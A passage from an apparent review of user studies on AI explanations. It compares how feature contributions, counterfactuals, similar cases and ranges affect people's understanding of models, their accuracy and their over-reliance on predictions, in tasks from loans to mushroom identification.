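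Participants each judged 32 cases, including some where the model was confident and others where it was not. For each case, they gave a first answer, saw the prediction with or without an explanation, and gave a final answer. A closing survey tested their understanding of the model with objective questions and asked how well they felt they understood it. Wang and Yin divided participants' trust into appropriate trust, undertrust and overtrust.

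In Wang and Yin's outline of the procedure, participants see the prediction and the explanation but no confidence figure, so they would have had to infer the model's confidence from the explanation. Contributions can make this possible. In the invented model, the 25-year-old's contributions point in different directions (+0.60, −0.25 and −0.18), while case C's all raise the score (+0.12 for age, +1.00 for priors and +0.12 for the charge). A reader who compares the two can see that the model's confidence is higher for C.

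On the recidivism task, feature contributions met more of the three aims than the other explanation types did. On the forest task, many of the explanations met none. *Guided By AI* (2024), a later paper that cites the recidivism result, describes the evidence as supporting feature contributions on uncertainty awareness and trust calibration.

One plausible reason is that people need some knowledge of a subject to judge the reasons for a prediction. People can consider whether seven priors should raise a defendant's score, but most couldn't say whether an area's elevation should raise the score for spruce or fir.

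However, the two tasks differ in ways other than familiarity that could have affected the results. They use different data and features, and one concerns people while the other concerns trees. In the pilot, Wang and Yin measured how much people thought they knew, but someone may feel knowledgeable about crime and still hold mistaken beliefs about who reoffends. An explanation that fits those beliefs could make a wrong prediction more convincing.

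The number of aims an explanation type meets doesn't measure how much it helps, either. The count weights understanding and trust calibration equally, though understanding may matter most to a developer and trust calibration matters most to someone deciding a case. A type that narrowly misses two aims would also look much worse than one that narrowly meets them.

### Does the result depend on a simple model?

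Feature contributions show exactly how an additive model reached its score, but they don't show rules that depend on several features together. We might therefore expect them to become less useful as the model becomes more complex.

Wang and Yin's 2022 follow-up, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested this in three randomised experiments, using two types of model that differ in complexity. On the task people knew more about, feature contributions still met more of the aims when the model was complex. Results for the unfamiliar task were again poor, and many explanations met none of the aims.

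This makes it less likely that the 2021 result came from one unusually simple model. Participants may still not have fully understood the complex model, because people can learn which predictions to distrust from a summary that leaves out much of how a model works.

### A loan study that expected contributions to win

From the 2022 results, Cau and Spano hypothesized that people who saw feature contributions would be the most accurate, though they acknowledged that meeting more of the three aims does not guarantee better decisions.

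Their 288 participants decided whether to accept or reject loan applications described by eleven features. The model was a random forest of 100 trees, trained on a public dataset of 614 applications, and it was right on about 83% of the applications kept aside for testing. Each of the six groups had 48 people. One group saw only the application, and another also saw the model's prediction, its confidence and its 83% test accuracy. The other four groups saw all of this and one of the following explanations:

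- Nearest neighbours. A table showed the three most similar applications from the training data and highlighted the values that differed from the present one. Each neighbour came with the model's prediction, not the true outcome.
- Feature contributions. A bar chart showed the SHAP value of each feature, with green for acceptance and purple for rejection.
- Counterfactuals. A table showed three changed versions of the application, generated by DiCE, with the changed values highlighted.
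- Rules. A method called Anchors looked for conditions that are enough to produce the same prediction at least 95% of the time. In the invented model, one such rule would be "25 or younger, with at least one prior". The display also gave the rule's precision, meaning how often the model makes that prediction when the rule applies, and its coverage, meaning the share of cases to which it applies. That rule would cover only A among the five past cases, or 20%.

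Participants first practised on eight applications and learned the true outcome after each one. They then judged eight more without feedback and received £0.12 for every correct decision. They gave only one answer per application, with the prediction and explanation already on the screen.

Cau and Spano deliberately included many model errors. The model was right on five of the eight applications (62.5%), well below the 83% accuracy that participants saw on the screen.

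### How large were the effects?

The estimated effect on accuracy was +0.39 in log-odds for counterfactuals (p = .0149) and +0.34 for contributions (p = .0349). Someone who would otherwise be right half the time would be right about 60% of the time with counterfactuals and 58% with contributions. Neither result met the significance threshold of .01, which the researchers had set because they were testing several hypotheses. Follow-up comparisons between pairs of groups showed no significant differences.

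The paper's abstract nevertheless states that counterfactuals improved overall accuracy and that contributions did not improve it compared with the other conditions. The numbers don't support such a sharp contrast, because the two estimates differ by only 0.05 and each has a standard error of 0.16. The 95% interval around the counterfactual estimate also runs from about 0.08 to 0.70, so a person who would otherwise be right half the time could be right between 52% and 67% of the time with counterfactuals.

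Cau and Spano describe the group without AI as their baseline, so their estimates most likely combine the effect of the explanation with the effects of the prediction, confidence and stated accuracy. The better control is the group that saw all the AI information but no explanation. None of the groups given explanations differed significantly from that group in accuracy.

Participants rated counterfactuals as significantly harder to understand than contributions (p = .015). Those who saw counterfactuals also rated the AI information as harder to understand than did those who saw no explanation (p = .039), although both groups saw that information in the same format. In written comments, six people found the counterfactuals helpful or easy to read, and six found them unclear or hard to trust. One participant said that going through several scenarios showed which attributes mattered most. Eight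 people found the contributions chart helpful, but ten wanted to know why the features had their weights.

The neighbour and counterfactual displays looked almost identical, but the neighbours had no measurable effect. This may be because a neighbour labelled only with the model's prediction often adds little information, while a counterfactual at least shows where the prediction changes. The loan study didn't label neighbours with their true outcomes, so it doesn't show whether doing so would help.

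Cau and Spano also checked whether explanations worked better for people who enjoy demanding mental tasks, a trait called need for cognition. They split participants at the median score. Among those who saw explanations, high and low scorers did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = .78) or in how difficult they found the task (p = .47).

### When the model was wrong

The model's confidence had a strong effect. High confidence more than tripled the odds that participants would agree with a prediction (+1.22 in log-odds), and it made decisions feel easier. But in the eight applications that counted, confidence was a poor guide to whether the model was right:

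| Model's prediction | Confidence | Number of cases | Participants who followed it, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | High | 2 | 87.9% |
| Correct | Low | 3 | 57.2% |
| Wrong | High | 2 | 79.2% |
| Wrong | Low | 1 | 72.1% |

The model was right on two of its four high-confidence predictions and three of its four low-confidence ones. A participant who followed every high-confidence prediction and rejected every low-confidence one would have got only three of the eight cases right, while one who always followed the model would have got five.

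Averaged over the cases, people who saw predictions followed 69.5% of the correct ones and 76.8% of the wrong ones. They were right 52.1% of the time, about ten percentage points below the model alone. No explanation was likely to produce good trust calibration while the number beside it made people more likely to follow the model's errors.

The confidence figures were also easy to misread. Cau and Spano calculated them from a measure of the model's uncertainty and rescaled them to run from 0 to 100. The low figures ranged from 9% to 43%. Someone who took 9% as the chance that a yes/no prediction was right would conclude that the opposite prediction was much more likely.

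A further analysis tested whether the effect of each explanation depended on the model being right. Counterfactuals had an effect of +0.87 on accuracy (p = .0015), with an interaction of −0.84 (p = .013), meaning that their effect was 0.84 lower when the model was right than when it was wrong. Their effect on agreement with the model was 0.98 higher when the model was right (p = .005).

Cau and Spano interpret this as a trade-off in which counterfactuals encourage people to follow correct predictions but sometimes confuse them when the prediction is correct. These effects can't both hold on average, because anyone who follows a correct yes/no prediction also gives the right answer.

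The results make more sense if wrong predictions are the reference category, as the wording of the analysis suggests. The +0.87 is then the effect on accuracy when the model was wrong. When the model was right, the effect was 0.87 − 0.84 = +0.03, which is close to zero. The positive interaction for agreement fits this pattern, because agreeing less with wrong predictions widens the gap in agreement between correct and wrong ones.

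An effect of +0.87 would be substantial, raising a 20% chance of a right answer to about 37%. This is the study's most interesting result for anyone worried about over-reliance, but it is fragile. It comes from an exploratory analysis with three wrong predictions per participant, and the interaction for accuracy again missed the .01 threshold. If the comparison is with the group that saw no AI, the result doesn't show that counterfactuals help people reject errors they would have accepted after seeing the prediction alone.

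The effect of counterfactuals on perceived difficulty similarly depended on whether the prediction was correct. On a seven-point scale, the effect was 0.48 points lower for correct predictions than for wrong ones (p = .0009). Participants may have noticed that something was wrong when the counterfactuals were hard to reconcile with the application, although the study did not test this.

### Can the designs explain the different rankings?

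The experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Recidivism and forest study (2021) | Loan study (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Importance, contributions, neighbours, counterfactuals | Contributions, neighbours, counterfactuals, rules |
| Familiarity with the task | 83% in a pilot knew more about recidivism | Average of 1.83 on a scale from 1 to 5 |
| Confidence figure | None listed in the procedure | Shown with every prediction |
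| Answers per case | Before and after the prediction | Once, with the prediction visible |
| Cases per participant | 32 | 8, after 8 for practice |
| Participants per group | About 156 and 112 | 48 |
| Main outcomes | Understanding, uncertainty awareness, trust calibration | Accuracy, agreement with the model, perceived difficulty |

The loan study provides very little evidence for a ranking, since contributions and counterfactuals had almost the same effect on accuracy. Wang and Yin's finding could also be true, because contributions might help people recognise uncertain predictions without making their decisions noticeably more accurate. The studies' abstracts favour different explanations, but that doesn't mean the studies contradict each other.

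Sample size may explain why the loan study found no clear winner. Each of its groups made 384 decisions in the main session, compared with about 5,000 per group on the recidivism task. Decisions by the same person are related, so the difference in precision is smaller than these totals suggest, but still considerable. Cau and Spano planned their sample to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a small advantage for contributions or any other type.

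The test used only eight applications, so the results also depend on which ones were chosen. Among the three correct predictions with low confidence, the share of people who followed the model ranged from 44.2% to 71.2%. A different set of applications could have changed the overall results, and perhaps the ranking of the explanations too.

Unfamiliarity with the task could account for the weak result for contributions. The loan participants had little experience of approving loans, and Wang and Yin had found the benefits on the task people knew more about. If loans resemble the less familiar forest task, a weak result is roughly what one would expect. But the two measures of familiarity are not equivalent, because someone who has never approved a loan may still have firm ideas about how income affects repayment. Familiarity also doesn't explain why counterfactuals would do any better.

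The confidence figure is another good candidate. If feature contributions help mainly by showing which predictions are uncertain, they add less when the screen already shows the figure. The loan study found no significant interaction between explanation type and high or low confidence, but this doesn't settle the question, because every group that saw a prediction also saw the figure. A test would need some groups that see predictions without it.

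Participants' reports of what they used are also inconclusive. During the main session, they ranked the application, the AI information and the explanation by importance. When Cau and Spano grouped the rankings by need for cognition, both halves placed the explanation above the AI information. When they grouped the rankings by model confidence, the two tied at low confidence, and the AI information ranked higher at high confidence. Both groupings divide the same rankings, so it is hard to see how both results could be right.

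The number of answers per case probably affected how much people followed the model, but it is a less convincing explanation for the ranking, because every group within a study followed the same procedure. It would change the ranking only if it affected some explanation types more than others, for example if contributions worked better for people who had already committed to an answer. Neither experiment tested this. Because people in the loan study gave only one answer per case, they may have agreed with a prediction without relying on it.

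How an explanation is displayed may matter more than its type. Three varied counterfactuals reveal more about a model than one does, because the reader can see which changes recur. Feature contributions can also look quite different depending on whether the screen shows the baseline and the total. Any result for either explanation type therefore applies to the particular display that was tested.

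### Other direct comparisons

*Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai, 2023) tested explanations of recidivism predictions, as the 2021 study had. It compared SHAP contributions with DiCE counterfactuals, the methods the loan study later used. The two types helped the 559 participants in different ways, and neither was better for every goal. This supports the view that the choice of outcome measure explains part of the conflict.

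*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also reported benefits for counterfactuals, as well as shortcomings for confidence scores. It tested six kinds of explanation, including feature importance, similar cases, decision trees and written explanations, against no explanation in a study of 286 people. An even split would put about 41 people in each of the seven conditions, so its ranking is as vulnerable to chance as the loan study's. Cau and Spano also cite a 2025 experiment by Chae and colleagues in which counterfactuals improved performance even though participants found them less satisfying and harder to understand.

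*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (April 2026) was less favourable to ordinary counterfactuals. It randomly assigned participants to see no explanation, feature-importance scores, counterfactuals with single values, or counterfactuals with ranges. Participants estimated both the true answer and the model's prediction, so the researchers could separate knowledge of the subject from knowledge of the model. Later in the experiment, the researchers measured trust through participants' behaviour.

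Only the ranges significantly improved both understanding and trust compared with the control group. The study did not confirm the benefits that earlier research had found for single-value counterfactuals. In an earlier experiment, VanNostrand and colleagues also found that ranges helped people answer questions about a loan model.

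## Which type helps people predict the model, and do they prefer it?

If a display shows the 25-year-old's contributions and their total of 0.40, anyone who knows that a positive total means "will reoffend" can name the model's prediction without understanding the model. A counterfactual also reveals the prediction. If the defendant would have to be 32 for the model to predict no further offence, the model must have predicted one at 25. Forward simulation therefore reveals little about understanding unless participants predict the model's output for cases the researchers haven't explained.

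### Predicting new cases and altered cases

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, kept the two sets of cases apart. They tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The students took two kinds of test:

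- In forward simulation, they studied 16 cases with the true labels and the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output for new cases. Next they studied the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted the new cases again.
- In counterfactual simulation, they saw a case, its true label and the model's prediction, and predicted the output for an altered version of the case. They then did this again with an explanation of the original prediction.

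The model was right on only half of the cases, so students couldn't do well by guessing the true answer.

Each student worked with one of five kinds of explanation at a time. LIME gave a weight for each of five features. Anchors gave rules. The prototype method showed the most similar of a set of typical cases, with scores for the features that mattered to the comparison. A fourth method showed a counterfactual and the steps leading to it, and the fifth combined the other four. The table gives the change in accuracy after students saw explanations, in percentage points, with results below p = .05 in bold:

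| Explanation | Film reviews | Tables | New cases | Altered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Rules | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Counterfactual with steps | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The columns for reviews and tables combine both kinds of test, and the columns for new and altered cases combine both datasets, so the same answers appear twice.

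The two statistically significant gains, for LIME on tables (p = .014) and prototypes on altered cases (p = .032), are both uncertain. One of the 20 comparisons would be expected to fall below .05 by chance, and most combinations of method and dataset were tested with three or four students. The 95% interval for LIME's gain on tables runs from about 2 to 20 points. No group repeated the test without explanations, so practice may account for part of any gain, although most methods produced little improvement.

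For tabular data, LIME showed the weights, the starting value and the total, so students could change a value and redo the sum. Doing this in the invented model shows that if the 25-year-old were 30, the age contribution would halve to +0.30, leaving a total of 0.10 and the same prediction.

This works only if the scores reflect what affects the model's predictions. For the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", LIME gave five words weights below 0.04, against a baseline of 0.91. Nobody could have predicted from such small weights that changing three of those words would flip the prediction from positive to negative, as it did. After seeing some type of explanation, students gave the right answer 7 times out of 13.

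The counterfactual with steps did not clearly help, even on altered cases, where one might expect it to help most. A counterfactual shows where the prediction flips as the case changes in one direction, but the altered case may differ from the original in another.

The prototype result is only indirect evidence about nearest-neighbour explanations. The method uses its own model, which predicts the class of the closest prototype, so the similar case determines the prediction. The display also included feature scores. The method did well on altered cases but not on new ones, which students had to predict from memory. Hase and Bansal therefore suggest that prototypes may help only when people can see them next to the case they are judging.

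VanNostrand and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which global feature importance helped people predict what a model would do but made them worse at detecting its mistakes.

### Learning a system from single sentences

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested whether people could learn how a system behaves from much shorter explanations. Their 127 online participants used an invented app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app applied a standard formula, rather than a trained model, to five features: units drunk, body weight, drinking time, gender, and whether the person had a full stomach.

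Participants first judged 40 people and saw the app's verdict after each answer. The control group saw only the verdict, for example that John was over the limit. The causal group read "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units", and the counterfactual group read that he would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Everyone then judged 40 new people without feedback or explanations, and rated their satisfaction with the explanations and their trust in the app.

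| Sentence shown | Accuracy over both phases | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Verdict only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People were more accurate with counterfactuals than with the verdict alone, by about four answers in 80 (p = .003). Accuracy with causal sentences did not differ significantly from accuracy with counterfactuals (p = .245) or with the verdict alone (p = .186). The explanations' effect did not differ significantly between the two phases, so the advantage did not depend on still receiving explanations.

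A causal sentence names only one contributing feature and doesn't give the size of its contribution, so the experiment can't show how counterfactuals compare with a full set of contributions. Wang and Yin's 2021 recidivism experiment comes closer to that comparison. According to a summary by VanNostrand and colleagues, feature scores and counterfactuals both improved measured understanding, by similar amounts. On the forest task, the only increase was in how well people who saw counterfactuals thought they understood the model.

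Whichever sentence they saw, Warren and colleagues' participants did better on the two binary features, gender and stomach fullness, than on weight, drinking time and units. They improved between the phases only on those two. The researchers think the number of possible values may matter more than the type of feature, since drinking time took 60 values in the study and gender only two. If so, people might also find the effect of a felony charge easier to learn than the effect of age in the invented model.

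People may also learn faster from some counterfactuals than from others. In Alien Zoo, an abstract game, people learned faster from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones. This result can help someone choose a method of generating counterfactuals, but because both groups saw counterfactuals, it can't show whether another type of explanation would have taught people more.

### Ranges instead of single values

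The housing experiment in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* used a random forest that estimated the prices of Dutch houses from ten features. The 236 participants saw no explanation, feature contributions, a counterfactual with single values, or a counterfactual with ranges. (The paper calls the contributions "feature importance scores", but they are SHAP values for individual predictions.) The counterfactuals described a house that the model would value at €50,000 less. The experiment had three stages:

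1. For 20 houses, participants saw the model's prediction with their assigned explanation and estimated the true price.
2. For another 20 houses, they saw only the features and estimated both the true price and the model's prediction. They received the answers and the explanation afterwards.
3. For 30 more houses, they chose whether the AI or they themselves should estimate the price. Smaller errors gave them a better chance of winning a gift card.

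In the first stage, people who saw ranges made smaller errors than people who saw no explanation, by 0.164 on the paper's transformed and standardised scale (p < .05). Errors were also smaller with single values (by 0.123, p = .079) and contributions (by 0.097, p = .163), but not significantly. The three estimates are close together, and the explanation types did not differ significantly from one another. The abstract's claim that the results "clearly show the superiority of interval explanations" over the other types is therefore too strong.

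The paper treats these smaller errors as a sign that participants understood the model better, but they could also have reduced their errors by staying closer to the model's prediction, which was on the screen. The second stage tested understanding more directly by asking participants to estimate what the model would predict, and none of the explanations made a significant difference there.

In the third stage, people who had seen ranges chose the AI significantly more often than the control group (p < .01). The estimated effect was 3.99 in log-odds, which would raise a person's rate of choosing the AI from 50% to 98%. Because this estimate is so extreme, its direction is more credible than its size. Contributions and single-value counterfactuals had no significant effect. When the researchers hid three of the ten features, the effect of ranges also disappeared, and every group chose the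 AI more than half the time.

Participants tended to make larger errors when they priced the houses themselves, so choosing the AI was often sensible. But the researchers did not vary the model's accuracy, and they say a study would need to do that to establish whether the extra trust was warranted.

Ranges had a much larger effect in VanNostrand and colleagues' loan experiment. People who saw ranges answered 9.24 of 12 questions correctly on average, compared with 5.46 for people who saw single values. The questions asked which change would get an application approved, whether the system would approve a new application, and which feature of an approved application was most likely to cause a rejection if it changed slightly. Participants could see the explanation throughout.

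People who can see the ranges can often read the answer from them, because the system will approve any application that falls inside every range. With a single value, people had to guess how far the approval extended, and 45 of the 125 people in that group described judging applications by how close they were to the counterfactual, which does not guarantee approval. The housing participants had no explanation to consult while they predicted the model's prices, which may be why ranges didn't help them. Ranges seem better for looking up what the model would do than for teaching people to predict it unaided.

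In VanNostrand and colleagues' study, people who saw explanations as number lines took about 6.0 minutes to answer the questions, compared with 8.2 minutes for people who read them as sentences. Ranges made people more confident than single values did when the explanation used sentences or a table of numbers, but not when it used number lines.

### Conclusions the explanation doesn't support

A feature-importance chart doesn't show the direction of a feature's effect, but someone who sees that age has the longest bar may still assume the model gives younger defendants higher scores.

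In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues measured how often people draw such conclusions. They showed 200 participants in the United Kingdom explanations of either a logistic model or a decision tree that predicted a person's risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body-mass index. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation: a bar chart of global feature importance, a plot showing how two features change the prediction for one person, a counterfactual in words, and the model itself, as an equation or a tree.

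For every explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. One was about information in the explanation, for example that glucose was the most important feature. The other was about something the explanation left out, so the right answer was always "cannot infer". With the feature-importance chart, the second statement could be that a higher body-mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk.

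Participants judged the first kind of statement correctly 85% of the time with the two-feature plot, 68% with feature importance, 53% with counterfactuals and 50% with the model itself. They recognised missing information most often with counterfactuals, but still only 39% of the time. The study's regression coefficients imply about 24% for the plot and 20% for feature importance. Random choice among the three answers would have been correct 33% of the time. People who saw the importance chart did worse, which suggests that they were drawing a conclusion from it rather than guessing.

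With feature importance, participants who missed the gap were also significantly more confident in their answers than those who noticed it. The difference was not significant with counterfactuals.

Another possible reason for the low scores is that some people may have relied on what they knew about diabetes instead of the chart, since most have probably heard that being overweight raises the risk. The result would be much the same for a decision-maker, who would still be basing a belief about the model on an assumption about the world.

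Counterfactuals may also look better here than they should. A participant who found them confusing and answered "cannot infer" to everything would do badly on the first kind of statement and perfectly on the second. Xuan and colleagues checked for this and found that less confident participants chose "cannot infer" only slightly more often, 1.95 times in eight questions compared with an average of 1.88. But they checked all four explanations together, which doesn't rule out the problem for counterfactuals alone. The statements also differed between explanations, and some may have been harder.

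The study did not include feature contributions. Xuan and colleagues cite work by Chromik and colleagues in which people misread contributions differently, treating the explanation of one prediction as a description of the whole model.

Stating an explanation's limits on the display might help, though Xuan and colleagues, who recommend this, did not test it. A caption under an importance chart could read "These bars do not show whether a feature raises or lowers the risk." The idea is promising because a short note in Tešić and Hahn's experiment reduced a similar mistake, treating a counterfactual as advice about causes.

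### Which explanations do people prefer?

People seem to like counterfactuals more than single causal sentences, but less than charts that cover all the features. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, counterfactuals were more satisfying than causal sentences (p = .002) and inspired more trust (p < .001). Xuan and colleagues' participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than importance charts or two-feature plots, and rated their level of detail as less sufficient than that of any other explanation they saw. In Cau and Spano's loan study, people who saw counterfactuals also rated them as harder to understand than contributions.

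A wish for more detail could explain this pattern. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which people appeared to prefer counterfactuals that changed three or four features, although designers usually aim to change as few as possible. But participants in Choudhury and colleagues' pilot, who imagined having to make the changes themselves, mostly chose the option with fewer changes.

The reader's role probably affects preferences more generally. Someone who has just been refused a loan can use a counterfactual to plan a new application, while a loan officer may only want to know whether the refusal was right. Some studies have asked people how fair or just a decision seems, which is closer to the applicant's concern. In one cited by Warren and colleagues, people judged explanations fairer and more appropriate when they described how the input would have to change than when they gave examples.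 According to VanNostrand and colleagues, another study found that counterfactuals made decisions seem more just, but that the scenario had a larger effect than the explanation.

Trust doesn't always rise with performance either. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* lists the 286-person comparison in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* both among studies where counterfactuals improved measured understanding and among those that could not confirm an effect on trust. A designer who chose explanations by trust ratings alone could have missed the improvement in understanding.

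In Hase and Bansal's experiment, students rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". On tables, LIME had the highest average rating (5.36) and the largest gain in accuracy. The combined display had the second-highest average (5.10) but improved accuracy by only 0.3 points. Prototypes had the lowest average on tables (4.20), although they were the only method with a clear benefit on altered cases across the two datasets.

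### What a satisfaction rating measures

Warren and colleagues also had the control group rate the explanations, although it had seen only verdicts such as "John is over the limit". Its satisfaction score of 25.9 was not significantly different from the counterfactual group's 27.8 (p = .369) or the causal group's 22.8. If verdicts that explain nothing can score this well, satisfaction can't be a reliable measure of how much people have learned.

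Hase and Bansal compared ratings with performance answer by answer. They estimated that an explanation rated 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points for tables, and between −2.9 and +5.2 for film reviews. Ratings may therefore be weakly related to usefulness or unrelated to it, and the study was too small to tell which. Even at the top of those ranges, only a large difference in ratings would suggest a noticeable difference in accuracy.

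VanNostrand and colleagues found a more favourable result, in that people who thought they understood the loan system, and who were more confident in their answers, also answered more questions correctly. Together, the two ratings accounted for 24% of the variation in scores. However, the analysis combined people who saw ranges with people who saw single values, and the ranges group had higher self-rated understanding, confidence and scores. That difference alone would produce a correlation, even if ratings were unrelated to scores within each group.

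Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a simulated app that recommended insulin doses. People who saw rules explaining why the app had given one recommendation and not another said they understood its decisions better than the control group did. But they were no better than the control group at predicting its recommendations, and they tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

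Ratings are still useful for finding displays that people can't read or may skip because they find them tiresome. Complaints about missing detail also show designers what readers are looking for. If two displays perform equally well in tests, it is reasonable to choose between them by ratings. For an easy-to-read format such as an importance chart, though, designers should ask readers at least one question that can't be answered from the explanation, as Xuan and colleagues did, because the people who misread the chart may be the most confident that they understood it.

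## Do similar cases expose model errors better than feature scores?

Someone who can predict a model's output may still accept its mistakes. Three research teams have compared how well similar cases and feature scores expose those mistakes. Similar cases usually did better, but they made people worse at catching errors in tests with photographs of dogs.

Two of the teams used heat maps as their feature scores, showing which parts of a photograph influenced the prediction. A heat map contains less information than a table of signed contributions, because pixels have no names and the map doesn't show how much a feature such as a dog's ears raised or lowered the score. It can highlight the dog's head whether the identification is right or wrong. A poor result for heat maps is therefore only weak evidence against tables of contributions.

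### Everyday objects and dog breeds

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 online participants to accept or reject a neural network's labels for photographs. About half judged images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories ranging from birds to cooking pots. The others judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. Everyone saw the predicted label and the model's confidence. Some groups also saw a heat map. For one group, it came from Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal values to find the regions that support the label. Another group saw the three training photographs of the predicted class that were closest to the image being judged.

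On ImageNet, participants were right 76.08% of the time with neighbours, 72.58% with Grad-CAM and 72.44% with the confidence figure alone. The researchers report a statistically significant advantage for neighbours over Grad-CAM, but not over confidence alone. On dog breeds, the order was reversed, with 57.20% for neighbours, 60.56% for Grad-CAM and 61.71% for confidence alone. The difference between neighbours and confidence alone was statistically significant.

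These averages come from an unusual mix of images. The model was right on a third of them and wrong on another third, and the rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered almost invisibly to make the model fail. In an appendix, Nguyen and colleagues give separate results for the unaltered photographs:

| Display | ImageNet, model right | ImageNet, model wrong | Dogs, model right | Dogs, model wrong |
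|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Three neighbours | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

On ImageNet, neighbours helped people a little with both correct and incorrect predictions. On dogs, they made people more willing to accept the model's label whether it was right or wrong, and over-reliance rose from 58% to 67%. Neighbours did more harm on the altered dog photographs, where the published averages imply that people's accuracy fell from roughly 68% with confidence alone to 58% with neighbours.

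Before each question, every participant, including those in the control group, read a definition of the predicted class and saw three random photographs that the model had confidently and correctly placed in it. The experiment therefore measures what the nearest examples add to typical ones, and it may understate what examples add to a label alone.

Another group saw heat maps from a program that marks the most prominent object in a photograph without using the classifier. They were right 72.06% of the time on ImageNet, almost the same as with Grad-CAM, so people probably learned little from either kind of map about whether the label was right. On dogs, this group caught the most errors (46.2%) but also rejected the most correct labels. The researchers think the maps' poor quality made people more inclined to reject labels, which would help them catch more errors even if they learned nothing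 from the maps.

The researchers also tested 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning on ImageNet. The six who saw neighbours averaged 76.67% accuracy, and the five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68.00%. The gap was much smaller on the altered images, where the model was always wrong. The neighbours group answered 47 of 64 correctly (73%), and the Grad-CAM group 32 of 46 (70%).

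### Why neighbours misled people about dogs

All three neighbours came from the predicted class, so their labels always agreed with the prediction, and only a visible mismatch with the photograph could warn people of an error. In one ImageNet example, the model labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. The neighbours were lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that bee-eaters don't have, so anyone could see the error. When the model confused a Gordon setter with a Bernese mountain dog, the neighbours showed a breed that most people couldn't tell from the dog in the photograph, which made the wrong prediction look well supported.

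Nguyen and colleagues also point out that most participants knew little about dog breeds. But people who saw neighbours were right 56.4% of the time on breeds they said they knew and 57.8% on the others. This suggests that the resemblance between breeds was the main problem. A lack of expertise may also have contributed, because knowing a breed may not be enough to distinguish it from a close relative.

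Confident errors were the hardest to catch. When the model was wrong about a dog with at least 80% confidence, people rejected its label 25.9% of the time when shown confidence alone and 18.8% when shown neighbours. One likely reason is that the program measured distances using the network's internal numbers. If those numbers place a setter firmly among the mountain dogs, the program will find mountain dogs that resemble it.

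*Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations* (Cau, Hauptmann et al., 2023) studied stock trading, which is difficult for both people and models. Examples increased people's over-reliance on the model when it was confident and wrong.

The dog result also depends on how often the model is right. The researchers reweighted their data to match the full set of dog photographs, about 71% of which the model labels correctly with high confidence. People accepted 97.5% of these labels when shown neighbours and 86.7% when shown only the model's confidence. After the reweighting, the neighbours group had the highest accuracy, 82.88%, slightly above the 81.14% from automatically accepting every label with at least 50% confidence. This happened because the reweighted data contained far fewer model errors, while people's ability to spot errors was unchanged.

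### Mushrooms, and explanations that reassure or debunk

*Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations on a task where a wrong decision could be fatal in real life. 501 online participants used a fictional app to decide which mushrooms to pick for a stew. A real image classifier gave a ranked list of possible species with percentages, and the app showed whether each species was edible. All the mushrooms had dangerous or harmless lookalikes, so the picture alone was rarely conclusive.

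One group saw only this information. The others also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, similar photographs, or a map that linked regions of the image to concepts relevant to mushrooms. In two earlier studies by the same team, with 410 online participants and 328 visitors to an arts festival, similar photographs and Grad-CAM together improved decisions. Most of the festival visitors who saw both and spoke to the researchers said they had looked mainly at the similar photographs. The new experiment tested the two separately and found that similar photographs improved decisions the most on average.

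The effects differed from mushroom to mushroom. As JKU VDS Lab's *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* explains, the researchers had judged in advance whether each explanation seemed to fit the prediction or raised doubts about it. A heat map that highlighted only odd patches of background, for example, would raise doubts. Combining this judgement with the model's correctness gives four situations:

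| | Explanation seems to fit | Explanation raises doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction right | Reassures, and people follow good advice | Misleads, and people may reject good advice |
| Prediction wrong | Misleads, and people may follow bad advice | Debunks, and people can overrule the error |

Neighbours and the concept maps seemed to help most when they reassured people about a correct prediction or exposed a wrong one. The evidence for exposing wrong predictions is limited, because only two mushrooms had both a wrong prediction and doubtful-looking neighbours. The neighbours group made clearly better decisions on those two.

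The researchers chose the mushrooms after looking through hundreds of predictions and made sure to include explanations of both kinds, so the average benefit depends partly on their selection. In ordinary use, the benefit depends on how often wrong predictions come with doubtful-looking neighbours, because a person in the forest can see whether the neighbours seem to fit but not whether the prediction is right. If most wrong predictions came with neighbours that seemed to fit, the app would mostly mislead people about its errors, as the dog photographs did.

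### Thinking aloud about incomes and professions

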